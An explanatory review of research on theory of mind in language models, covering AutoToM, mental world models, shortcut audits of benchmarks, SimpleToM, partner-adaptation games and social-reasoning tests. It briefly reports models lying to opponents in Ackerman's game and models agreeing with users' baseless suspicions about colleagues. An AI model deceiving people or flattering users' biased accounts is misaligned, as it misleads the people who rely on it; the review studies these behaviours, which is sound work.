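In one story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her noticing, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM first includes only what she observes and believes, which gives even odds. The entropy is 0.693, so the score is −0.733. This is too low, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to use roses she knows are damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score rises to −0.195.

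Across five tests, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o alone and 82.7 percent when the researchers specified the variables by hand. The largest improvement over GPT-4o was on MMToM-QA, where accuracy rose from 44.0 to 75.5 percent. But on ToMi questions about where an object really was, accuracy fell from 100 to 93 percent. These questions require no inference about minds, so AutoToM's extra steps could only introduce errors.

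Another weakness of the scoring rule is that entropy measures how confident the system is in its answer, not how well the model explains what happened. The threshold is also lenient. With two possible answers and two mental variables, the search stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.64. A model that omits the decisive motive can therefore pass if it happens to give one answer a probability that high.

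### Mental world models

A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action. Most predict physical changes. In January 2026, the review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* criticized research on mental states as still piecemeal, with many studies covering only beliefs. Several proposals for mental world models followed within the year. These proposals use the term for rather different systems and measure different things.

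*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that predicts the physical and the mental state together. In one scenario, Alice secretly wants to delay Bob's search for a folder and has six options, such as tearing up the folder, covering it with a newspaper or sending him to look elsewhere. The system works out what Alice can observe and predicts the outcome of each option. It then rates each outcome by whether it is physically possible, fits Alice's state of mind and is socially appropriate.

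All eight language models that Fei and Zhao tested predicted people's decisions best with the full system. Leaving out the mental state made every model worse, especially in scenes between people. They also replaced individual stages with correct, human-written versions, and found that most of the remaining gap to human performance came from predicting the next state. In Zhou and colleagues' error analysis, the main problem was instead recording the current state. The tasks differ, since a question about a finished story doesn't require a prediction. Fei and Zhao built their test around their own framework, so it can't show whether they chose the right variables.

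Their system predicts the physical and the mental changes separately, each from the same starting point. Sun and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. Suppose somebody watches a button being pressed that opens a door half the time. If the two predictions are independent, they will disagree in half of all cases, with the watcher believing that an open door is closed or that a closed door is open. SocialDreamer therefore predicts the physical change first and makes the mental change depend on it.

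SocialDreamer also keeps several hypotheses about the other person, each with a probability. For every hypothesis, it predicts several replies to a proposed action and chooses its action with all of them in mind. When the real reply arrives, it updates the probabilities:

P(hypothesis | reply) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(reply | hypothesis, action)

If Alice asks Bob for a later deadline and he asks why she needs it, the hypothesis that he is open to an exception becomes more likely. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes a similar cycle, in which each forecast helps interpret the next observation of a person.

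On the SOTOPIA role-plays, SocialDreamer scored 4.49, compared with 3.58 for Foresee and Act. Removing the updating lowered its score to 4.21, and removing the predicted replies as well lowered it to 3.93. Its advantage looks less impressive in the bargaining tasks. It closed 35 of 45 deals and Foresee and Act only 17, but its completed deals scored slightly lower on average (3.26 against 3.35). Its score for financial benefits was negative over all the role-plays, and it did worse than both alternatives when the characters competed over how to divide things. Much of its success seems to come from making concessions, which doesn't necessarily mean that it understands the other side better.

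*Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, 2026) describes the most elaborate system, which draws partly on seventh-century Buddhist psychology. The system rates 40 mental factors for each of up to three ways a person might interpret an event. Past events continue to influence these ratings, and the influence of important events fades more slowly. On DynToM, a test about how mental states change over time, the system answered 96.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 84.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap was largest on questions about why a mental state had changed (97.5 against 43.8 percent). The gap was much smaller on RecToM, which uses conversations about recommendations (94.0 against 89.5 percent).

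Wang and Tong set many of the system's numbers by hand. For example, a person's interpretation of an event makes up 35 percent of each factor's rating, and the person's resulting thoughts 30 percent. Accuracy fell when Wang and Tong removed whole components, but this doesn't establish that a mind has these 40 factors or that the weights are right.

The problem also occurs in video generation. *MindWorldBench* (2026) tested image-to-video systems by changing only what a character knew or wanted. Most systems were better at keeping the visible scene correct than at showing the action that fitted the character's state of mind.

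### Choosing the variables

All of these methods reduce an open-ended social situation to a limited description that a program or a second model can work with. A person or a model still has to decide what to include. Ying and colleagues specify the possible actions for LIRAS. AutoToM chooses from a short list of observations, beliefs, goals and beliefs about other people's minds, which already allows 30 combinations at each time step. S³AP has no fixed list of mental states, but its parser has to predict which ones will matter before it receives the question.

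A wrong choice at this stage can be hard to notice afterwards. Suppose the woman in the kitchen might also want sugar, which is kept with the tea. If the three goals are equally likely beforehand, seeing her open the tea cupboard gives tea and sugar a probability of 0.45 each and coffee 0.10. An observer who never thought of sugar would be 82 percent sure of tea. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the probabilities add up to 1 however many motives are missing. A system could look for actions that are unlikely under every hypothesis it has. That would help if she opened the fridge, but not when she opens the tea cupboard, because someone who wanted tea would do the same.

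Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise that a variable is relevant. In every system that builds its own model of a scene, the language model selects the relevant variables, using the same knowledge of people that it would use to answer directly. Explicit methods therefore help most where that knowledge is sufficient and the difficulty is in keeping track of information or calculating.

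They also use more compute per question. AutoToM averaged about 30 calls to GPT-4o and 11,300 tokens per question. S³AP uses less because one record can serve every question about a story. It also scored higher on ParaToMi than AutoToM's published result with the same model. However, Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce that result, and their own run of AutoToM scored only 48.5 percent.

Trained models have since done better on nested beliefs with fewer tokens per question. AutoToM reached 72.5 percent on the shortest Hi-ToM stories with about 12,000 tokens per question, while Claude Sonnet 4 did far better in Du and colleagues' experiment with less than a tenth as many. The two used different selections of questions, and Claude is a newer model than GPT-4o, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the method. But for small models trained to answer such questions with short traces,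 most of the computation behind their improvement happens once, during training, instead of on every question. The case for LIRAS is stronger on problems like the lunch trucks, where the answer is a set of probabilities and o3 was much further from people's judgments than LIRAS was.

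## Tests that ask about mental states, and how they are passed without tracking them

In most theory-of-mind tests for language models, the model reads a story or a conversation, answers a question about what somebody believes or wants, and scores a point if its answer matches the official one.

The tests get their official answers in different ways. He and colleagues' program for Hi-ToM builds stories from a list of 30 rooms, 37 objects, 39 containers and 40 names, and takes the answers from its own record of events. ToMi works similarly. ExploreToM's program also searches for sequences of events that a particular model gets wrong. Sahin and colleagues note that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 percent on stories chosen this way. In ToMATO, language models play the speakers and write down the speakers' thoughts, which supply the answers.

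A right answer shows only that the model's method and the intended one give the same answer for that story. A model that always names the first container would be right about Sally without using the fact that she left the room. Whether such a rule works for a whole test depends on how much the stories vary.

### Searching for shortcuts

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM scored over 95 percent on third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5 percent on the easier first- and second-order ones. They then audited eight popular datasets for shortcuts:

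1. They take a small sample of questions and answers, balanced across question types, belief orders and answers.
2. They ask a language model to propose rules that might give the right answers, such as "choose the last container mentioned".
3. They turn each rule into a short program and run it on other questions from the same dataset.
4. They compare its accuracy A with a baseline A₀, which is the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer. The rule counts as a shortcut if A − A₀ is at least 0.2 and a statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation (p < 0.05).

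A separate check looks for surface features that give the answer away, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story. For a feature Z and the correctness Y of an option, it computes the mutual information

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

and divides it by the entropy of Y. The result is 1 if the feature reveals the correct option every time and 0 if it reveals nothing. Zhong and colleagues average this over all features and flag a dataset at 0.15 or more. The average can hide a problem, since one perfect clue among ten features would score only 0.1 if the other nine were useless.

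Four of the eight datasets failed the audit. These are the main rules:

| Dataset | Rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Asked for a room, name the only or most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Asked for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question says "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If it says "beginning", name the first container | 98% |
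| FANToM | Asked whether somebody knows something, say yes if a shortened version of the conversation contains their name | 85% |
| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's place when the outermost person left | 95% overall, 99% at third and fourth order |

The two ExploreToM rules together answer 87 percent of its questions, even though its stories were made to be hard for one model. Its yes-or-no questions are also unbalanced. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* reports that "yes" is the right answer to 22 percent of all its questions and "no" to 4 percent, so always answering yes would be right on about 85 percent of the yes-or-no questions.

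The ToMi rules are less damning because the last container is the correct answer to questions about where an apple really is, and those questions don't test belief tracking. The audit's threshold doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a correct method, since a program that solved every question properly would also beat the baseline by 0.2.

A shortcut in a dataset also doesn't mean that a given model uses it. GPT-4o scored over 10 points lower than the rules on the datasets that failed, so it can't have been following the rules consistently. Zhong and colleagues consider such datasets acceptable for testing but harmful for training, because a model can learn the rule.

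### The Hi-ToM rule on the pear story

The outermost person in a nested question is the first one named. In the pear story, Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, followed by Charlotte and Benjamin. Aiden then moves it to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella puts it back in the red treasure chest. Suppose the question is where Emma thinks Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. The pear was in the suitcase when Emma left, so the rule gives the correct answer, "blue suitcase", without using the other three names.

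The rule fails when the question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks the pear is. It gives "red treasure chest", but the correct answer is still the suitcase. If we ignore the claims people make afterwards, the suitcase is the correct answer to all 120 fourth-order questions with four different names, because at least two of the four people left while the pear was in it. The rule gets the 72 questions that begin with Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin right and the other 48 wrong, so it scores 60 percent.

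This is far below 99 percent, and a second audit, by You and colleagues, makes the higher figure hard to explain. It checked how often the answer to a fourth-order Hi-ToM question matches either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's real final place. In stories without claims, it matched 89 percent of the time. One of those shorter versions asks what the outermost person believes, so a rule based on that person's last exit should score no higher than 89 percent. Zhong and colleagues may have scored different questions, or they may have meant a rule based on whoever in the chain left first. That rule would do very well, but in a simple story like this one it is the correct method. *UserHarness* (2026) describes the method in general terms: a nested belief changes only with events visible to everyone in the chain.

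### Effective order

You and colleagues' audit gives clearer evidence that Hi-ToM's nested questions are easier than they look. They shorten each question to its first name, its first two names and so on, and find the event that settles each version. The number of different events is the question's effective order. For the question that begins with Isabella, it works out like this:

| Whose belief | Event that settles it | Answer |
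|---|---|---|
| Isabella's | Isabella moves the pear | red treasure chest |
| Isabella's about Aiden's | Aiden moves the pear | blue crate |
| Isabella's about Aiden's about Benjamin's | Emma moves the pear | blue suitcase |
| Isabella's about Aiden's about Benjamin's about Emma's | Emma moves the pear | blue suitcase |

Three different events appear in the table, so this fourth-order question has an effective order of three. The question that begins with Emma has an effective order of one, because her move determines the answer to every version.

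Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and their average effective order is 2.07. Among second-order questions, 36 percent of ToMi's questions and 7 percent of ExploreToM's location questions depend on two events. You et al. also examined the test in which GPT-4 had reached adult level on questions up to the sixth order. The reader counts as one level in that test, and its hardest statements nest three or four mental states. None had an effective order above three.

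People also do better on such collapsed questions. In a small experiment by You and colleagues, participants answered 41.7 percent of fourth-order questions correctly when some levels collapsed or a simpler question had the same answer, but only 6.7 percent when every level depended on a different event. When models answered fourth-order questions wrongly, 75 percent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50 percent of Qwen3-32B's were the right answer to a shorter version of the question.

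A high effective order doesn't rule out every shortcut. In You and colleagues' own test, the deepest level of belief always depends on one of the earliest events. They suspect that GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth because naming an early location is sometimes correct.

### Tracking and motives

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions are easy to exploit when a model can answer them just by tracking events, and that questions about intentions are harder to exploit. All four datasets that failed mainly ask questions that test tracking, while the four that passed (OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM) also ask about intentions, attitudes or other states of mind.

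The difference between closed and open states may explain this. A program can always compute the answer to a question about a closed state. Lei and colleagues reduce questions about nested beliefs to ordinary questions about where an object is. They keep only the events that the first person could know about, and then only those that the next person could know about from the first person's point of view. If the stories are too uniform, an even shorter program can answer the question. A motive is harder to compute from a list of events, because the same action can have many motives.

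But eight datasets are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways. FANToM failed partly because of a phrase in its answer options, and such a phrase could just as easily have spoiled a question about intentions. The datasets that passed also contain plenty of tracking questions, such as OpenToM's questions about where objects are and ToMATO's questions about what speakers know. A better comparison would run the same search for rules separately on the belief questions and the intention questions of one dataset.

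A simple rule may also answer some questions about attitudes. In one OpenToM story, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, and then a banana is moved away from him. The test asks whether his attitude to this is positive, neutral or negative. Comparing what he likes with what happened would mostly be enough to answer. Even so, after supervised fine-tuning on OpenToM, a model with 7 billion parameters scored only 65 percent on such questions, compared with 99 percent on the simplest location questions. If the attitude questions had an equally easy shortcut, the model would probably have learned it during training.

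### Changing one word

Counterfactual tests examine the model instead of the dataset. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 find the words in a story that determine the answer, change as little as possible to flip the correct answer, and check the result. If Matthew hates bananas in the edited story, for example, he would presumably be pleased to see one taken away. A model that relies on the words that determine the answer should change its answer too.

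They summarise the results with a lower bound on consistency, the share of originally correct answers that the model also gets right after the change:

lower bound = (A_original + A_changed − 1) / A_original

If a model is right about 90 percent of the original stories and 80 percent of the changed ones, it must be right about both versions in at least 70 percent of cases, so its consistency is at least 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. The bound needs only the two overall scores. It is therefore not an actual count of how often the model changed its answer, and the true figure could be higher, up to A_changed / A_original (or 1, if that is smaller). This gives the following ranges for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters:

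| Test and training | Original stories | Changed stories | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, none | 45.0% | 46.0% | 0 | 1 |
| OpenToM, supervised fine-tuning | 83.1% | 66.0% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| OpenToM, reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| ToMATO, none | 69.0% | 68.0% | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| ToMATO, supervised fine-tuning | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
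| ToMATO, reinforcement learning with reasoning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The ranges for the two kinds of training barely overlap on either test, so the model trained with reinforcement learning was almost certainly more consistent than the other trained model. It reasoned before answering and was rewarded for correct answers. The bounds for the untrained model on OpenToM give no information about its consistency.

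Zhong and colleagues see this as evidence that reinforcement learning ties the model's reasoning to the causes of the right answer. The result rules out methods that ignore the changed word, but a simple rule that used the word, such as "loved and taken away means negative", would also pass. They also found that most of this model's remaining errors came from changes that left the right answer unclear.

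### True-belief controls

In the simplest false-belief stories, the right answer is always the object's original place, so a model could pass by naming that place every time. Tests can correct for this by including stories in which the character knows the object has moved. *TimeToM* (2024) describes an example from ToMi in which Anne knows the celery's new location only if she is in the room when Sally moves it. A model that always names the original place gets every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. It averages 50 percent on an even mixture of the two, and scores zero if it must get both versions of a story right to earn a point.

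Scoring both versions together would also have exposed o3-mini, which did much worse on true beliefs at high effort.

The controls need to vary too, because if characters with true beliefs always stay in the room, a model can identify the false beliefs from the word "exited" alone. One ToMi story avoids this by having Hunter leave only after he watches Amelia move some jeans to a treasure chest. He still knows where they are, so the answer depends on when he left as well as whether he did.

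Sahin and colleagues go further by keeping the answer the same while changing whether the belief is true. In one story, a food truck leaves Elm Avenue without Alice seeing it, and in the other, she watches it move there. She believes the truck is on Elm Avenue in both stories, but she is right only in the second. The answer therefore can't explain any difference in how a model processes the two stories internally.

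### Open answers and human disagreement

Answer options can give away the answer, as the phrase "does not provide" does in FANToM. Having the model write its own answer avoids this. A program can easily check an answer that names a container, but a judge has to assess explanations of why somebody did something.

Language models often mark the answers, and their judgments differ. *CoMMET* (2026), a test with pictures as well as text, compared three of these models with human experts on 53 of GPT-4o's answers that the models had judged inconsistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments matched the experts' on 74 percent of these answers, GPT 5.4's on 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's on 45 percent. Agreement would be higher across all answers, since these were only the disputed ones. But a model's score on such questions evidently depends on which marker is used.

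People don't always agree with official answers either. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected people's answers to questions from nine AI benchmarks and found that they matched the official ones only 69.7 percent of the time on average. On one question, participants rated how strongly a statement supported something, from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 69, but the official answer was "unsupportive". The paper recommends using people's answers, including how much they vary, as the standard. If 60 percent of people think a character is embarrassed and 40 percent think she is angry, a single official answer hides that the story supports both readings.

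Using people's answers as a test's standard makes sense for questions about motives and feelings, but less so for questions about false beliefs, which people can get plainly wrong. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely a mistaken character is to look there. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the "curse of knowledge". Such a test would reward a model for making the same mistake.

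### Social questions about video

In *SocialReasonBench*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) got checkable answers to more open questions by using clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches with the player's decisions. The game's script, flowchart and relationship scores show what each decision leads to, so the researchers can check even answers about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. The test has 532 questions with six options each, and it changes the characters' names to make it harder for models to rely on what they have read about the game.

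These are the percentages of correct answers for people and two of the eight models tested:

| Question about | Questions | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 74 | 93 | 84 | 85 |
| Next action | 78 | 88 | 67 | 74 |
| Emotions | 120 | 91 | 70 | 77 |
| Changes in a relationship | 94 | 89 | 83 | 55 |
| Moral dilemmas | 21 | 86 | 67 | 29 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 50 | 88 | 62 | 50 |
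| Earlier causes | 95 | 86 | 71 | 56 |

Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed since. The two can't be compared directly, because Gemini received the full video with sound and GPT-4o received only 32 still images. Gemini may have had another advantage, because models from the same family helped write the questions. Both models came closer to human performance on questions about intentions than on those about alternative outcomes, so a question about a motive isn't necessarily hard for a model, even if simple rules can't answer it.

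The game's record shows what happened in the game, which may differ from what would happen among real people. In one scene, an agent can send a police helicopter away or keep it nearby, and the question is what would happen if the agent refused to send it away. GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from the rotors, but in the game the helicopter makes another character more agitated. People answered 88 percent of such questions correctly, so the clips usually contain enough clues, but GPT-4o's mistake was partly about how the game's writers think.

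For moral dilemmas, the record can't provide a right answer, so the option most players chose counts as correct. The question is then about players' preferences, and players may have chosen an option just to see what would happen.

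## Tests that require acting on another's mental state

In one test story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Recent models almost always correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet many often predict that she will report it instead of paying.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories like this and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators approved in every respect. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which could alert a model to what the test is about. Each story comes with three questions, all with two possible answers: whether Mary knows about the mould, what she will do next, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. These are the percentages of correct answers for 5 of the 21 models:

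| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so GPT-4o's 15 percent reflects a consistent mistake. It seems to judge Mary by what the reader knows.

Prompting the models to think step by step helped only somewhat. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning treated safety as the neighbour's main concern and predicted a call to animal control, although the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake. Including a model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 percent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 percent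 on judgment. GPT-4o still reached only 42 percent on judgment.

The test has no equivalent of the true-belief controls in other tests. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "not aware" would get every awareness question right, which makes the high scores in the first column weaker evidence than they look. The behaviour question is the clearest of the three, while the judgment question also depends on what a model takes "reasonable" to mean, since buying mouldy food turns out badly even for someone who couldn't have known about the mould.

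### Adapting to a partner

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They argue that most benchmarks measure only the literal kind. This limitation matters less when testing people, because a person who expects her opponent to play Rock will reliably play Paper.

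To test whether this also holds for language models, they had several play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always made the same move. They measured functional theory of mind by the average regret per round,

regret = (1/T) × Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, r* is the reward for the best response and r is the reward the player actually got. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Someone who plays at random earns 0 on average when the best response would earn 1, and so has a regret of 1.

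| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 70B predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves in Rock, Paper, Scissors but still did about as badly as a random player. Choosing each move a third of the time is the game's Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but it misses most of the available points against someone who always plays Rock. Riemer and colleagues used separate prompts for predicting and playing, so the model may not have predicted the opponent's move when choosing its own.

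These models date from 2023 and did not reason before they moved. The game also requires very little insight into minds. The program in the last row has no concept of beliefs or goals, yet it did best by learning which moves worked and counting the opponent's moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care about whether an agent adapts, not how. But a model could therefore pass their test without representing anyone's mental state.

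When players were less predictable, the models in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (2026) did not improve their predictions over several rounds because they missed the patterns in the players' choices. Unlike people, the models also failed to recognise a player's motives and apply them in a new context.

### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*) designed a game in which the right move depends on what each player knows. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players see objects being put into containers and moved between them only while they are in the room, but they can see who enters and leaves even from outside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the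 model can ask another player what is in a container or tell another player, truthfully or not. Either action loses half a point. The model can also pass without losing any points.

| Task | Who answers | The two situations | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | the model | it is still in the room, or it left while others stayed | pass, or ask B |
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B is still in the room, or B left and missed a change | pass, or tell B |
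| True vs False Belief | B | B left and is still right, or B left and is now wrong | pass, or tell B |
| Teammate vs Opponent | varies | information would help the model's own team, or the other one | ask or tell, or else pass or lie |

Always choosing the same action scores 50 percent on each task. Ackerman gave 28 models, all released since May 2024, ten versions of each of 26 scenarios. Ten people recruited from Slack channels about AI alignment played one version of each scenario and did well on all four tasks. They may be better at such puzzles than most people, so Ackerman uses their results mainly to show that the game is clear and playable.

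Ackerman reports three main findings:

- Without reasoning, models from before mid-2025 failed every task.
- More recent models reached human level at modelling other players, even without reasoning.
- No model did clearly better than chance on Self Knowledge unless it could reason first. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks.

More detailed results for seven models complicate the first two findings. These are the percentages for five of them, without reasoning:

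| Model | Self Knowledge | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Teammate vs Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 76.7 | 53.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |

GPT-4o, first released in 2024, did well on Teammate Knowledge, so not every older model failed every task. But a high score on that task may not mean much, because B has a false belief in every scenario where B has left the room, and a model could score 100 percent by following the rule "tell B if B is outside". The same rule would score 50 percent on True vs False Belief, where B is always outside. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98 and 60 percent on the two tasks, close to what the rule would score. Only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both, so it is the best evidence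 among the seven models for the second finding.

Reasoning helped most when the right action was to say nothing. In one scenario, C puts an orange in a bag, and then B and C leave. B will have to say what is in the bag. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it inferred that B had seen the orange go in, and it said nothing.

Models that reasoned also lied more, and some lied well. A lie is worth telling only if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, so lying well requires knowing what the opponent currently believes. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that character training may be the reason.

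#### Knowing what to do with a belief

Ackerman also replaced the game's choice of action with simple questions. Six of the seven models could follow the one-word answer format. They correctly said what B falsely believed in 99.7 percent of cases, and whether B knew a container's contents in 95 percent. Several of these models had done poorly on True vs False Belief, so they could report B's belief even though they had failed to act on it, much like the models in *SimpleToM*.

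Another version replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The seven models' average score on True vs False Belief rose from 64 to 97 percent, but seven weaker models hardly improved (43 to 50 percent). Models evidently need some general ability to turn a record of beliefs into a decision, as they did with the written records in S³AP. For the more capable models, the difficulty was working out the beliefs in a form they could use to choose an action.

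#### Recognising one's own ignorance

In a typical Self Knowledge scenario, C puts an apple in a box and the model leaves the room. The model will have to say what is in the box. Without reasoning, GPT-5 chose to pass. With reasoning, it inferred that the others, who were still in the room, could have moved the apple, so it asked B.

Passing can be a reasonable choice under this scoring. Asking B loses half a point but guarantees a full one, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing gains p points on average, where p is the probability that the apple is still there. Asking is therefore better only if p is below one half, and the scenario gives no information about how often players move things. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily.

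But the payoffs can't fully explain the results. When the six models were asked only whether they knew for certain what the container held, they were right just 61.5 percent of the time on average. And when given the list of what everyone knew, six of the seven models chose correctly every time, even though the payoffs were the same. That list did include a hint, though, in the form of a reminder that things can happen while the model is out of the room.

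Models that referred to themselves as "I" in their reasoning tended to do better than those that wrote "you", though very frequent use of "I" was associated with insisting that they knew the answer. This is only a correlation, but it fits Ackerman's view that the models have trouble representing themselves as a player subject to the same rules as everyone else.

#### Cognitive load

Ackerman then made the scenarios harder in two ways. One set had more events, but no more changes in what the players knew or believed. Another had more of these changes, but the same number of events as a comparison set. For example, B's belief could become false when somebody moved an object and true again when it was put back.

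When models answered without reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects on their scores, while extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered scores on some of the tasks about other players. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the successful models were tracking beliefs, and that they may hold them in something like a limited working memory. The first conclusion is plausible, because the score of a model that only checked whether B was outside at the end should not depend on how often B's belief had changed.

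The comparison with working memory is more speculative. Human working memory is usually described as limited in how many items it can hold at once, whereas here the model had to make more updates in sequence. As with the shuffled objects, more updates could lower accuracy without any memory store filling up. Reasoning models were also sensitive to additional belief changes, even though they could write down the intermediate states.

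In a test by Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, a model has to make another character believe something by moving objects and sending people to different rooms, without telling the character anything. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, but its performance varied more than theirs when the context changed.

### Motives behind a one-sided account

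All of these games have a small set of actions and known rules. The question of why a colleague has been unfriendly is much more open-ended, and usually nobody can check a chatbot's answer. Zorik Gekhman and Amir Taubenfeld describe a way around this problem in *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, a Google Research blog post from 25 November 2026 about a paper published in September.

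One framework simulates a social situation with several language-model agents. One agent, the target, has a hidden motive and interacts with the others, including one that stands for the user. The user agent then tells the assistant under test what happened, and the assistant has to work out which details matter and infer the target's motive. The researchers can check the answer because they chose the motive before the simulation.

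The assistant has to think about two people, because everything it learns about the target has passed through the user. Suppose a user says that a colleague criticised her draft to make her look bad, and that helpful and hostile criticism are equally likely beforehand. A fairly secure user might describe 90 percent of hostile criticism this way, but only 10 percent of helpful criticism. The colleague was then hostile with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. For an insecure user, the figures might be 95 and 70 percent, which lowers the probability to 58 percent. The same sentence should therefore lead to different conclusions depending on who says it. (These numbers are invented.)

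The researchers can make the simulated user more confident or less secure. They tested 12 models and published a dataset of more than 20,000 examples, according to the Chinese news report *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (凤凰网, 2026). The models were clearly better at identifying the motive when they observed the events themselves than when the user described them. A biased account lowered their accuracy further, and some models agreed with suspicions that had no basis in the events. The models also tended to need more detail than people did.

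Longer conversations did not reliably help, even though they gave the assistant a chance to ask questions. Models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said, which could reinforce an early mistake. Further messages from the same user also aren't independent evidence. If a user repeats that her colleague is hostile, the assistant learns nothing new, but it might help if she quotes the colleague's exact words.

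Presetting the target's motive guarantees a right answer, but the target may still behave in a way that fits several motives. The target is also a language model simulating how a jealous or well-meaning person behaves, and an assistant that represents such people similarly may infer its motive more easily than a real colleague's. Comparing a model's accuracy with its own accuracy after seeing the full events helps with the first problem, because both scores depend on how clearly the events reveal the motive.

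Models can partly allow for a source's bias. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* found that in controlled experiments they gave less weight to biased sources, much as people do. Their judgments of real sponsored adverts followed the rational pattern less closely, partly because of other, distracting information. Making the advertisers' intentions and incentives more prominent brought the judgments considerably closer to that pattern. An insecure user's bias may be harder to allow for than an advertiser's, because she believes her own account and isn't trying to sell anything.

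### Role-play scored by a judge

SOTOPIA, the role-play environment from 2023 in which researchers tested Foresee and Act and SocialDreamer, puts two characters into a situation such as a sale or a disagreement between friends. Each has a personality, a private goal and sometimes a secret. After the conversation, a judge model reads the transcript along with the characters' profiles and goals, and scores each character on seven scales:

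| What the judge rates | Range |
|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 |
| Behaving believably | 0 to 10 |
| Gaining new information | 0 to 10 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 |
| Respecting social rules | −10 to 0 |

Hidden goals are essential to the design. *Is this the real life?* (2024) compared conversations between two separate models with ones in which a single model was given all the information and wrote both parts. The single-model conversations make models look more socially capable than they are, because the model can lead both characters to a convenient agreement without either having to find out what the other wants.

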